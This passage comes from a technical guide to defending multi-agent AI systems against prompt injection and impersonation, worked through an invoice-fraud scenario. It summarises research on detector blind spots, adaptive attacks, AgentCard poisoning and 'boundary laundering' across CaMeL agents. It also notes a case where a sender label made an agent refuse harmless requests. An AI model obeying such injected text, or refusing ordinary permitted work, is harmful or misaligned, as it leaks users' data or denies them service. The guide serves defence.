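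Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, prove that this leaves room for an attacker. Suppose every honest message scores at least γ, the margin. Suppose also that the score is smooth, in the sense that moving a vector by a distance d changes its score by at most L × d. L is called the Lipschitz constant. A message at distance d from the nearest honest one then scores at least:

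γ − L × d

This is at least zero when d ≤ γ/L, so the defence must accept every message within γ/L of an honest one, including hostile messages.

If honest messages all score at least 2 and L is 10, the defence accepts everything within a distance of 0.2 of an honest message. A hostile message at distance 0.15 scores at least 2 − 10 × 0.15 = 0.5 and passes. Training on crude attacks can widen this zone, because when honest and hostile examples lie far apart, the scorer can fit them with a larger margin γ, which increases the distance within which it must accept messages.

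A defender can shrink the zone by raising the threshold above zero or by using a scorer that changes more steeply, but either change makes the filter more likely to block honest messages with slightly unusual wording. The theorem does not guarantee that the zone contains a harmful message. That depends on the task, so Zhang and colleagues tested it.

In the experiments, groups of agents discussed questions over several rounds while hostile members pushed for a wrong answer. With Llama 3.1 8B and general-knowledge questions, the group answered 65% correctly when nobody attacked. An obvious attack cut this to 21.4%, and G-Safeguard raised it to 42.4%. The researchers then tried three attacks designed to make hostile messages hard to tell from honest ones. Average accuracy under these attacks was 38.8% without a defence, 39.3% with G-Safeguard and 32.6% with GUARDIAN. These defences can silence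 honest members by mistake.

The distances between messages help explain why. Under the three subtler attacks, hostile messages were on average 0.156 to 0.205 from honest ones, while honest messages that disagreed with each other were 0.152 to 0.239 apart. A defence strict enough to remove the attacker would also have removed honest disagreement. On school mathematics problems, however, G-Safeguard raised the same model's accuracy under these attacks from 58.6% to 66.7%.

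Zhang and colleagues propose judging a message by the confidence of the model that wrote it, a signal that the text does not contain. As a model writes, it gives every possible next word fragment a probability p. The entropy, −Σ p log p, is high when the model spreads its probability over many fragments. Their defence averages the highest entropies in a message and treats a high average as low confidence. It then either withholds the message or attaches the confidence score so that the receiving agent can give the message less weight. This raised average accuracy to 52.7% on the general-knowledge questions and 77.7% on the mathematics problems.

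Confidence becomes less useful for telling hostile agents from honest ones as agents repeat what they have heard. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing, its score fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.66 in the second and 0.55 in the third. When the defence withheld low-confidence messages from the start, the third-round score was 0.75. Contamination also spread faster where more agents could talk to each other. The final attack success rate was 16% in the sparsest network and 48% where every agent heard every other.

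Token confidence probably would not protect Supplier Records. The hostile agents in the experiment were models told to argue for wrong answers, which may well have lowered their confidence. An honest Invoice Reader that copies an account number from a fraudulent email has no such reason for low confidence. The score also has to come from the computer that runs the sending model, so an attacker who owns that computer, as with a malicious outside agent, can report any score. Finally, the attacks in the experiment were designed to fool the vectors, not the confidence score.

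### Newer detectors

Better detectors have appeared since. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen on the kind of text that an agent's tools return. The test material came from AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant with access to email, travel and banking tools; τ-bench, which simulates customer service; and BIPIA, the collection of emails, tables and code that also supplied the injections in *Confidently Wrong*. The table shows five of the detectors, with false alarms measured at each detector's standard threshold and detection rates measured at thresholds that flag 1% of harmless text.

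| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

These results are consistent with Prompt Guard 2's poor performance in *Confidently Wrong*. Prompt Guard 2 often catches AgentDojo's attacks, which openly address the model and give it orders, but it misses most of BIPIA's, which do not.

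Training data explains much of the remaining difference in scores. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attack texts in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts, which did not help. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs's training data did not overlap with any of the three collections, but it did include injections inside documents and tool results. Detectors seem to work on inputs similar in form to their training inputs, so builders have reason to be wary of a high benchmark score until they know what the detector was trained on.

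False alarm rates were more predictable than detection rates. A detector that flagged a lot of harmless text on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too. A single false alarm may stop a whole task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, which would have stopped 69% of tasks. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message reporting only that a password had been updated.

A small detector can outperform frontier models that are only prompted for the task. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites. On held-out HTML pages, the paper's 0.8-billion-parameter detector caught about 98% of injections and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% but wrongly flagged 14% of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly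 flagged only 4% but caught about 80% of injections. The small detector cost around $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

That result is impressive, with two reservations. The detector was trained and tested on pages from the same collection, which Liu's findings suggest inflates its score. The collection also included only pages where language models had recognised the injection by at least four of six votes, so the test could not include injections that blended in well enough to fool the models.

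Chen and colleagues also found that models often follow injections they can detect. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, it flagged the injection when asked separately whether the page contained one. This is a good reason to run detection as a separate step, even with the same model.

All of Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, and Liu expects an attacker who adapts to a particular detector to lower every detection rate.

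### How well current models resist on their own

The agent's own model may ignore an injection that gets past the filter, and models have become much better at this. One of the largest public tests is a recurring competition run by the security company Gray Swan. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. In the edition covered by *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

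Newer models do even better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* called Claude Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external test of this kind.

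The success rate of a single attempt is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. VentureBeat reports that in one test of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) using a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, was far more resistant. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against this model was 0.1% for one attempt and still near zero after 100.

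The attacker can also be an AI that learns from each failure. In *BrowseSafe++*, injections copied unchanged from the collection succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks across seven models. An automated attacker then revised each one for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something, rather than distort an answer, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

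Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker from sixteen agents that worked in teams and shared notes. It had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios to make an agent call an unrelated tool. The researchers tested the Gemini models with all external defences switched off. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 34% and 10%. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted all 320 attempts in 1% of scenarios.

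These figures are for attacks by Gemini 4 Argon, and the results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. When the weaker Gemini Flash models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios. A model that looks safe today may therefore look less safe once attackers have better models, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

In some ways the test was harsher than real life. The attacker received a detailed score after every attempt, whereas a thief who emails invoices may learn only whether the money arrived. The unrelated tool calls were also mostly harmless, so detecting danger was not a defence. But using harmless calls makes the test more relevant to the invoice system, because changing a supplier's bank account is also a routine action.

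Combining defences helps further. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that attack success "drops to ~0" when a robust model, injection probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode are used together. Kurakin and colleagues also conclude that defences should not rely only on training the model. The tests of current models put the hostile text in web pages, files and tool results, so little is known about how well these models resist a malicious request from a trusted fellow agent.

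### Where to put a filter

In the invoice system, the best place for a filter is in front of Invoice Reader, where it can check suppliers' emails. At that point, any malicious text is still in the attacker's own words and has the same form as the better detectors' training data. If the company connects an outside agent, it should also filter that agent's replies before other agents repeat them.

Liu advises measuring false alarms on the agent's own traffic and counting how many tasks they would stop. The company could run a few candidate detectors on several thousand old supplier emails and count how many genuine invoices each would delay. The test should also include fraudulent bank-change notices, since a detector that catches crude injections may miss all of these notices.

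When the filter flags an email, the system can set it aside for an employee and carry on with the other invoices. The system should not trust an email more because the filter didn't flag it. However low the filter's score, Supplier Records should not change an account until someone has confirmed the change with the supplier by phone. The system also should not pass the score along with the email as evidence of safety, because a missed attack can get the same low score as an honest email.

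A reviewer can check the design by imagining that the filter passes every message. If a payment or a change of account could then go through without the usual confirmation, the company is depending on the filter. Otherwise, the filter's failures only create some extra work. If ten fraudulent notices arrive in a month and the filter stops nine, the clerk who phones suppliers has one to deal with instead of ten and is less likely to get careless.

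Alarms can also reveal an attack in progress. A run of flagged emails in supplier 417's name is a good reason to call the supplier and recheck recent requests that passed. A lack of alarms is weaker evidence that there is no attack, because an attacker can download many of these detectors and test messages privately until one passes.

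## Proving which agent sent a message

A digital signature lets the receiver verify a message's origin mathematically, whereas a filter has to guess it from the wording. An outsider therefore can't pose as Orchestrator, however well they imitate its style.

Each agent has a pair of keys, two long numbers that a program generates together. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key can check signatures but can't make them, so anyone may have it. To sign a message, a program first computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the message changes. It then computes:

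signature = Sign(private key, digest)

The receiver recomputes the message's digest and runs Verify(public key, digest, signature). The check succeeds only if someone signed exactly that message with the matching private key.

A shared password would be weaker. If all four agents used one secret to mark their messages, each could check the others' marks but also forge them, so a hijacked Invoice Reader could send messages as Orchestrator.

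### From registration to verification

1. **Register each agent.** An administrator records its name, the program and machine it runs on, and who is responsible for it.
2. **Issue a short-lived credential.** An issuing service checks that the program asking really is Invoice Reader, for example by the machine and user account it runs under. It then issues a certificate that ties the name to a public key and expires within hours.
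3. **Keep the private key outside the model.** A separate signing service holds it. The model can't leak a key it has never read, although an injection can still make the model ask for signatures.
4. **Sign each message.** The signing service fills in the sender and the time itself, so the model can't put another agent's name there.
5. **Verify before the receiving model sees the message.** Ordinary code discards any message that fails. If the check came later, the text might already have influenced the model.

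Proof-carrying messages (PCM), a protocol published in October 2026, follows much the same pattern. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a design in which no agent ever holds a key. A signing service, which can run under a different user account or on a different machine, signs only in the name of the agent calling it.

The verifier and the agent must also interpret each message the same way. Ghosh wrote two verifiers separately, and at first they disagreed on 5 of 879 test messages because they handled impossibly large numbers differently. An attacker could exploit such a difference by sending a message that the verifier interprets as harmless but the agent interprets as something else. PCM therefore rejects ambiguous numbers. In the invoice system, bank account numbers should be text because a program that treats them as numbers may drop leading zeros.

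### What the signature has to cover

A signature protects only the fields it covers. Suppose Orchestrator and Supplier Records exchange signed messages about supplier 417's bank account. Signing each field below blocks a different attack.

| Signed field | What an attacker can do if the signature leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Sender | A hijacked Invoice Reader signs a request with its own key and puts Orchestrator's name on it. Supplier Records finds a member's valid signature and believes the name. |
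| Recipient | Orchestrator sends a trial change to a test copy of Supplier Records. The attacker forwards it to the real one. |
| Task | Orchestrator signs "go ahead with the change" for another supplier. The attacker moves that message into the task about supplier 417. |
| Sequence number | A clerk discovers a fraudulent change and has Orchestrator reverse it. The thief sends the earlier signed request again, which restores the thief's account. |
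| Expiry | The attacker intercepts a signed request and delivers it weeks later, after the clerk has called off the change. Supplier Records has never seen it before and carries it out. |
| Digest of the body | The attacker keeps Orchestrator's signed header and swaps in another account number. |
| Digest of the message being answered | Supplier Records asks Orchestrator to confirm the old account and later the thief's. The attacker attaches the signed "yes" from the first question to the second. |

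With sequence numbers, the receiver stores the last number from each sender and accepts only higher ones. PCM instead gives each message a timestamp and a random number that the receiver accepts only once. By default, the receiver rejects messages more than 300 seconds old. It also rejects any message signed before its current record begins, because after a restart it has no record of what it accepted earlier. If the company runs several copies of Supplier Records, they need to share this record, or each copy may accept the same message once.

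Ghosh modelled a common way of signing web requests, with a time limit and a list of used numbers held in memory. This method caught 30 of 50 replayed messages, and ten of the misses came after the receiver had restarted and lost its list. PCM caught all 50, but its message format has no separate fields for the task or the message being answered, so a builder who needs them must include them in the request itself.

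### Securing the connection or the message

Mutual TLS uses the same encryption that protects ordinary websites, but both programs present certificates when they connect. Each program therefore knows which program is at the other end, and nobody on the network between them can read or alter their messages. Existing software implements most of this. If the four agents connect to each other directly, mutual TLS is probably enough to stop forgery and alteration.

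TLS protects a message only while it travels over a connection. If Orchestrator leaves its requests in a message queue, Supplier Records has a secure connection to the queue but no proof of who wrote each request. A signature stays with the message through queues and storage, and an investigator can still check it months later. A company that uses a queue should sign its messages and keep using TLS, because a signature doesn't hide what a message contains.

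Forwarding causes a similar problem because A2A identifies callers by their connection, so an agent knows only the agent that called it directly. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can expose a login. Suppose Orchestrator delegates a task to an outside agent, which passes part of it to another agent that needs a login. The request for the login comes back through the chain without naming the agent that needs it. An employee sees a request that appears to come from Orchestrator, and a malicious agent in the middle can keep any login that passes through it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) advises sending credentials over a separate channel for this reason. *A2ABreak* also proposes that each request carry a signed record of who started the task and who delegated it, and that each credential be tied to the agent meant to use it.

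### One identity per agent, copy or task

The company might run ten copies of Invoice Reader at busy times. If they share one identity, they are easy to administer, but anyone who steals its key can pose as any of them. Nobody can tell which copy sent a bad message, and revoking the key stops every copy.

If each running copy of an agent (often called an instance) has its own identity, the company can shut out one copy and leave the other nine working. Issuing a separate credential for each task limits the damage further, since a thief who steals one while Invoice Reader is handling an invoice can't use it for the next. However, the issuing service must then create many more credentials, and no work can start if that service is down.

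For the invoice system, giving each copy of an agent its own credential and including the task number in every signed message seems a sensible default. Issuing a new credential for each task makes more sense for an outside agent that the company uses only occasionally. PCM takes a middle course by naming both the agent and its run (one session of that agent) in each message.

### What A2A and other standards require

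AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, a summary of version 1.0, quotes the specification as requiring encrypted web connections in production and authentication of every incoming request. The receiving agent can choose the authentication method, from an API key to mutual TLS. An API key is a secret that the caller sends with each request, so anyone who copies it can use it. Two systems can therefore both comply with A2A but have very different levels of protection.

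In A2A, signing an AgentCard, the description an agent publishes of itself, is optional. Ghumare explains that version 0.3 of the protocol introduced card signatures and version 1.0 set the procedure. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, so that the same content always gives the same digest, and signs it. Unless clients check the signature, an attacker could copy a trusted agent's card, change only the web address and receive the tasks meant for that agent. According to AG2's *card signing* documentation, the signature remains valid when a client stores the card or gets it through a registry. But the signature covers only the card, and A2A leaves messages unsigned.

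Other standards can fill some of the gaps. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, gives each program a name and a short-lived certificate that can work with mutual TLS. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a standard for signing web requests that AI agents can use, though it wasn't designed for them. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a proposal for agents, would let an agent show different parts of its card to different clients and prove that it holds the right key. The US standards institute NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026.

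| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connections in production, authentication of every request | Required by A2A 1.0 |
| Signed AgentCards | Optional in A2A 1.0 |
| Signed messages, proof of who started a delegated task | Not part of A2A 1.0 |
| SPIFFE, the IETF standard for signing web requests | Published standards, not required by A2A |
| AgentCards with selective disclosure | An individual's IETF draft |
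| NIST's work on agent identity | A concept paper with no binding requirements |
| PCM | Version 0.1, with only draft rules for carrying it over A2A and MCP |

### Telling the model who sent a message

After code has verified a message, the model may still need a label identifying the sender, usually a line of text above the message. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested how well such labels work without signatures. In 1,200 trials, an attacking agent used A2A to ask three agent programs to install a tool that would steal a decoy file. A weak label indicated only that the message had arrived over A2A. A strong label, backed by the system instructions, identified the message as untrusted and sent by another agent. In half of the trials, the attacker's message began with a line falsely claiming that it came directly from the user.

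The table shows how often the model complied with at least part of the attack, out of 100 trials per figure. The trials without a label were additional.

| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label and false user line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |
| Hermes | – | 72% | 34% | 52% |

The strong label helped all three programs, but on Claude Code and Hermes a single false line undid much of the benefit. The small drop on OpenClaw could easily be due to chance. All three programs ran on Chinese models, so the Claude Code figures don't measure Claude models.

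Other text in the model's context could matter even more than the label. In a separate test with one model, a stored memory that a similar request had succeeded raised the rate from 40% to 81%, while a memory of failure cut it to 6%. The strong label also led Claude Code running GLM-5.3 to refuse all 20 harmless requests to register a calculator, which it had completed without the label.

It is uncertain how much the labels help, because Han ran the trials without labels at a different time from those with them. In a smaller same-day comparison, the rate was lower with the weak label by 10 percentage points on OpenClaw and 17 on Claude Code, but both differences could be due to chance.

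Han warns against applying these results to signed messages, since a receiver that can verify the source could determine that the user didn't write the false line. That is true of the code that checks the signature, but the line could still fool the model, because a genuine agent can validly sign a message body that contains it. The experiment didn't test this. To be safe, the builder should have code make decisions based on the verified sender's name, instead of relying on the model to take it into account.

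### What a valid signature doesn't show

Signatures stop forged and altered messages, and also replayed ones if the receiver checks freshness. They don't stop relayed injections. If Invoice Reader acts on a thief's email by requesting a change of account, its request carries a valid signature and passes every check at Supplier Records. Signatures also don't stop hostile members, which can sign any message. The attacker in Han's trials held a valid credential, so authentication alone would have let all of its messages through. A signature does show which agent sent a bad message, so the company knows which one to shut out.

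AgentCards have the same limitation. In Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, a demonstration by a maker of security-testing products, a malicious hotel-booking agent hid instructions in its card's description. The agent looking for a hotel gave the card to its model, which sent the user's personal and payment details to the attacker before making the booking as usual. Keysight gives no success rate. Signing the card wouldn't have helped, because the malicious agent wrote the card and could have signed it.

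A card can also list skills the agent doesn't have. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the signature confirms only who published the card. They propose that a third party the client already trusts should sign for particular skills. That would help the company choose a competent agent to verify bank accounts, but it wouldn't guarantee that the agent behaves honestly afterwards.

### Messages that carry evidence

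PCM addresses part of this problem by having the sender attach evidence that it could not have written itself. A change to supplier 417's account could work like this:

1. Orchestrator proposes the change. The signing service records the exact supplier and account number and asks a named clerk to approve them.
2. The clerk's answer goes into a log that agents can't write to.
3. Orchestrator writes its request to Supplier Records and claims that the clerk approved it. It attaches the records of the proposal, the approval request and the answer, each with a proof that the record is in the log. For a log of n records, a proof needs at most about log₂ n digests, or 20 for a million records.
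4. The signing service signs the whole message, including the evidence.
5. Code at Supplier Records checks the signature, recipient, freshness and evidence, and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

The receiver rejects a message if its claim fails verification. A message with an unproven claim can go through, but with a warning that the claim rests on the sender's word. In a stricter mode, the receiver also rejects messages that lack a required proof. The company should use that mode for bank account changes.

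PCM can check only four kinds of claim. For claims about tests, websites and files, a separate program must run the action or observe the connection, because an agent's own report never counts as proof.

| Claim | What the receiver can verify | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved this request | A named person approved these exact details | That the person checked them properly, for example by phoning the supplier |
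| The tests passed | A specific test command ran and reported success | That the tests were meaningful and the code hasn't changed since |
| The agent reached a website | A connection took place | That the agent reported the contents correctly |
| The agent wrote a file | The agent wrote these exact contents to this location | That the file is still the same, unless the receiver has it and can check |
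| Anything else, such as "supplier 417 sent this notice" | Nothing | The whole claim |

The clerk's approval also needs a request number. Without one, the evidence would support any later message in the same run that requests the same change, even one sent after the clerk reversed it.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 were false in some way. Some made false claims about events, while others misused genuine evidence, exceeded the sender's permissions or replayed old messages. For comparison, Ghosh modelled what receivers could check with existing protocols.

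| What the receiver checks | False messages accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed AgentCards | 712 |
| Signed web requests with replay checks | 682 |
| Proofs that records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed payment permissions (AP2) | 504 |
| The previous three checks combined | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 of the false messages and marked 76 as unproven. The ten it accepted all cited something that had been true but no longer was, such as a successful test from before the code changed. PCM proved 76 of 78 honest claims that came with suitable evidence. It wrongly rejected the other two, which concerned websites that the agent had reached but that returned an error. Verification took about a millisecond, though a sender may have to wait about a second for its evidence to be ready.

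These results are promising, but the comparison favours PCM. Most of the false messages came from genuine senders, which ordinary signatures aren't meant to catch. Ghosh also designed both the protocol and the test, and modelled the other protocols from their specifications instead of running the real software. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, including some that used approval of a $5 refund to request $50. Ghosh fixed the faults behind 13 of those errors, then tested again on largely the same messages. An attacker who looks for new weaknesses may therefore succeed more often than 10 times in 712.

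The proof of approval is the part that helps the invoice company, because a relayed injection can make Orchestrator ask for a new account but can't produce the clerk's approval. An attacker can still deceive the clerk, so the company still needs to phone the supplier.

### Stolen keys and outside agents

An attacker who steals Orchestrator's key can sign messages as Orchestrator until the credential expires or other agents stop accepting it. A one-hour credential limits the misuse to an hour, unless the attacker also controls the machine and can keep renewing the credential. To revoke a key sooner, the company has to tell every receiver, and a receiver that stores an old list of valid keys may keep accepting the stolen one.

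A central signing service makes it easier to shut out an agent whose key hasn't leaked. In PCM, the service can refuse to sign for a quarantined agent, which stops new messages at once. But the service is also a more valuable target, because whoever steals its key can sign as any agent with any date and can invent supporting records. Ghosh advises receivers to remove a leaked key and treat everything they have accepted since the leak as unverified. PCM 0.1 also can't revoke a grant, which permits an agent to make certain requests for up to 24 hours. If the service's key is stolen, the invoice company should pause payments and reconfirm all recent account changes with the suppliers.

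To verify messages from outside agents, a company has to decide whose keys to trust. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the operator has to decide which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do after a revocation. An AgentCard can include a web address for its own key, but an impostor's card can point to the impostor's key. Lotfi and colleagues therefore propose that clients use sources they already trust to obtain the keys for verifying claims about an agent's skills. The company should likewise get its bank-verification provider's key through a known contact, and the contract should specify how quickly the provider must report a stolen key.

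The company should also record which organisation issued each identity. Another company may have its own agent called Orchestrator, and a receiver that checks only the name could confuse the two.

Two customers of the same outside agent can interfere with each other even when both are properly identified. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A 1.0 doesn't require an agent to check who owns a conversation. If another customer of the bank-verification provider learned the identifier of the company's conversation about supplier 417, that customer could add messages to it and influence later answers. The researchers found this and 10 other weaknesses by analysing the specification, so a particular provider's software may already prevent it. They reported it to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on a fix. Before connecting the provider's agent, the company should ask whether the agent ties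 each conversation to the customer who started it.

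## Keeping outside data from becoming instructions to the next agent

Signatures don't stop a relayed injection, because the agent passing on the attacker's text is genuine. To stop the injection, the system has to track which parts of a message came from outside and keep agents from following instructions in those parts.

Operating systems solve a similar problem by marking some areas of memory as data, which the processor then won't run as instructions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that language models have no widely adopted equivalent. The designs below work around this by controlling which text each model reads.

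### CaMeL: one agent, two models

The idea goes back to software developer Simon Willison. His *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which has no tools and is the only one that reads outside text. Ordinary code passes data between them and stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as $VAR1, so the privileged model can issue the instruction "display $VAR1 to the user" without seeing what $VAR1 contains. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

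It also didn't stop attackers from changing the data a plan used. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model looks up Bob's address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the model return a different address. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though its plan is sound.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, was a response to this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how its parts work together:

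1. **The planner** is a model that sees only the trusted request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which sets out the tools to call, the order, and where each result goes.
2. **The quarantined model** extracts values from outside text when the program asks for them. It can't call tools or change the program.
3. **The interpreter** is ordinary code that runs the program. It tags every value with its provenance, the record of where the value came from and what it passed through. An address extracted from an email inherits the email's tag.

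Before each tool call, the interpreter can check the tags against rules. One rule might let it send an email to a known address but have it ask the user about an address that came from the meeting notes. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that these rules run only when the program calls a tool, because some of the facts they need don't exist earlier.

Even without such rules, the fixed program gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted information determines which tool calls can happen and in what order. An injected instruction can't add a step, though it can still corrupt a value.

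### Three protected agents, one successful attack

CaMeL protects a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) examined what happens when several CaMeL agents work together. The system had an orchestrator, a SQL Agent that could query a database, and a Notification Agent that could send emails and Slack messages. Each agent ran CaMeL without extra rules, using GPT-5.2 for both of CaMeL's models. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

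1. The orchestrator's planner wrote a program with three steps: get the applicant information from the SQL Agent, have the quarantined model summarise it, and ask the Notification Agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The SQL Agent's planner wrote a single database query. The result included the planted instruction, but it travelled back as a stored value that neither planner read.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the sentence asking the Notification Agent to message Julie.
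4. The Notification Agent treated that whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner read the planted instruction along with the rest and wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the attacker.

The first two agents wrote the same programs they would have written without the attack, and the Notification Agent followed its own program. Every agent therefore had control-flow integrity, but the system still leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent handles as untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next agent. Willison had warned in 2023 about feeding one model's output into another. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but the researchers give no success rate for it.

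Protecting each agent stops attacks that must take over the first agent to read the hostile text. In one such attack, from *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), text in public data makes a SQL agent open a private database. When Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack against CaMeL agents, it failed in all five trials because the hostile text could not add a query to the private database to the SQL agent's program.

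### Why individual protection does not add up

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem is general. They consider hierarchies in which a parent agent calls child agents as if they were tools, and each child treats its parent as its user. The invoice system is such a hierarchy, with Orchestrator as the parent of the other three agents.

The proof rests on what the researchers call an expressivity assumption, which says that agents can carry out two fairly ordinary kinds of instruction:

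- For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call it and return the result.
- For any two tools, some instruction makes the agent call the first and then give the second an input that depends on the result. A child agent counts as a tool, and both tools can be the same one.

If this holds, any hierarchy with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually. The argument starts with the agent that can call the untrusted source, which must have either a child or a parent.

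If an agent that can call an untrusted source has a child agent, some instruction will make it call the source and then send the child a request that depends on the result. The child's planner reads that request, so the child's program depends on untrusted data.

If an agent that reads outside data has a parent, the parent can ask it to call the source and return the result, then call it again with a request that depends on that result. The agent then follows instructions in text that it safely handled as data a moment earlier. This can happen with only two agents, so Orchestrator and Invoice Reader could have this problem without Supplier Records.

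The theorem shows only that some instruction exposes the system. A company that runs one fixed workflow and composes each message with code instead of a model may never give such an instruction. But an orchestrator is mostly for using one agent's results in requests to another, so banning this altogether would make it nearly useless. It is better to ban those results only from the part of a request that the next planner reads.

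### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues do this with an extension called multi-CaMeL. Normally, a parent sends its child one piece of text. In multi-CaMeL, it sends instructions and data as separate inputs. The child's planner reads the instructions, in `message`, but doesn't see the data, a set of named values in `variables`. The planner can write a program that fetches a variable by name, but the program fetches it only while running, when the plan can no longer change.

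The parent's model could still put outside text in the wrong place by mistake, so the interpreter enforces the separation with two rules:

1. The message may not depend on any tool output. A reply from another agent counts as tool output.
2. Values in the data channel keep their provenance tags when they pass to another agent.

The first rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity because the user's request determines the top agent's program, which contains the possible messages to its children. Those messages determine the children's programs, and so on down the hierarchy. The second rule is needed to check individual values. Without it, an account number from an email would reach Supplier Records with no sign of where it came from.

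Neither rule involves inspecting content, so the interpreter would block even a harmless "thank you" from a supplier's email if the program tried to put it in a message.

In the invoice system, a simplified version of Orchestrator's program might look like this:

```
invoice = invoice_reader(
    message="Read the newest invoice email. Extract the supplier
             number, amount, due date and any new bank account.",
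    variables={}
)

if invoice.new_account:
    supplier_records(
        message="Record a proposed change of bank account.
                 Leave the account on file as it is.",
        variables={"supplier": invoice.supplier,
                   "new_account": invoice.new_account}
    )
```

Supplier Records' planner reads only the two sentences in the second message, which Orchestrator's planner wrote before anyone opened the email. If the thief's email also asks for a list of all suppliers' bank details, at worst that request ends up in a variable that no planner will read. The thief's account number does reach Supplier Records, but it is tagged as coming from an email. The number stays a proposal until a clerk has phoned the supplier.

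Developers can get much of this protection without CaMeL by writing fixed wording for each kind of request and putting outside values in separate fields, as long as ordinary code handles those fields and the receiving agent's main model never reads them. A good place to start reviewing an existing system is the code that joins a tool result or another agent's reply to the text of a new request, because boundary laundering can happen there.

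### Results on attacks

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo, a simulated assistant that many detector tests use. They kept its 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals but divided the tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. In the banking tasks, for example, one agent handles payments, another reads files and a third manages the account. This barely changed how many tasks unprotected models completed.

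They tested five models in three settings, with 949 attacks on each model in each setting. In the "Individual" setting, each agent ran CaMeL but could write to the others freely.

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | Individual | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
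| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
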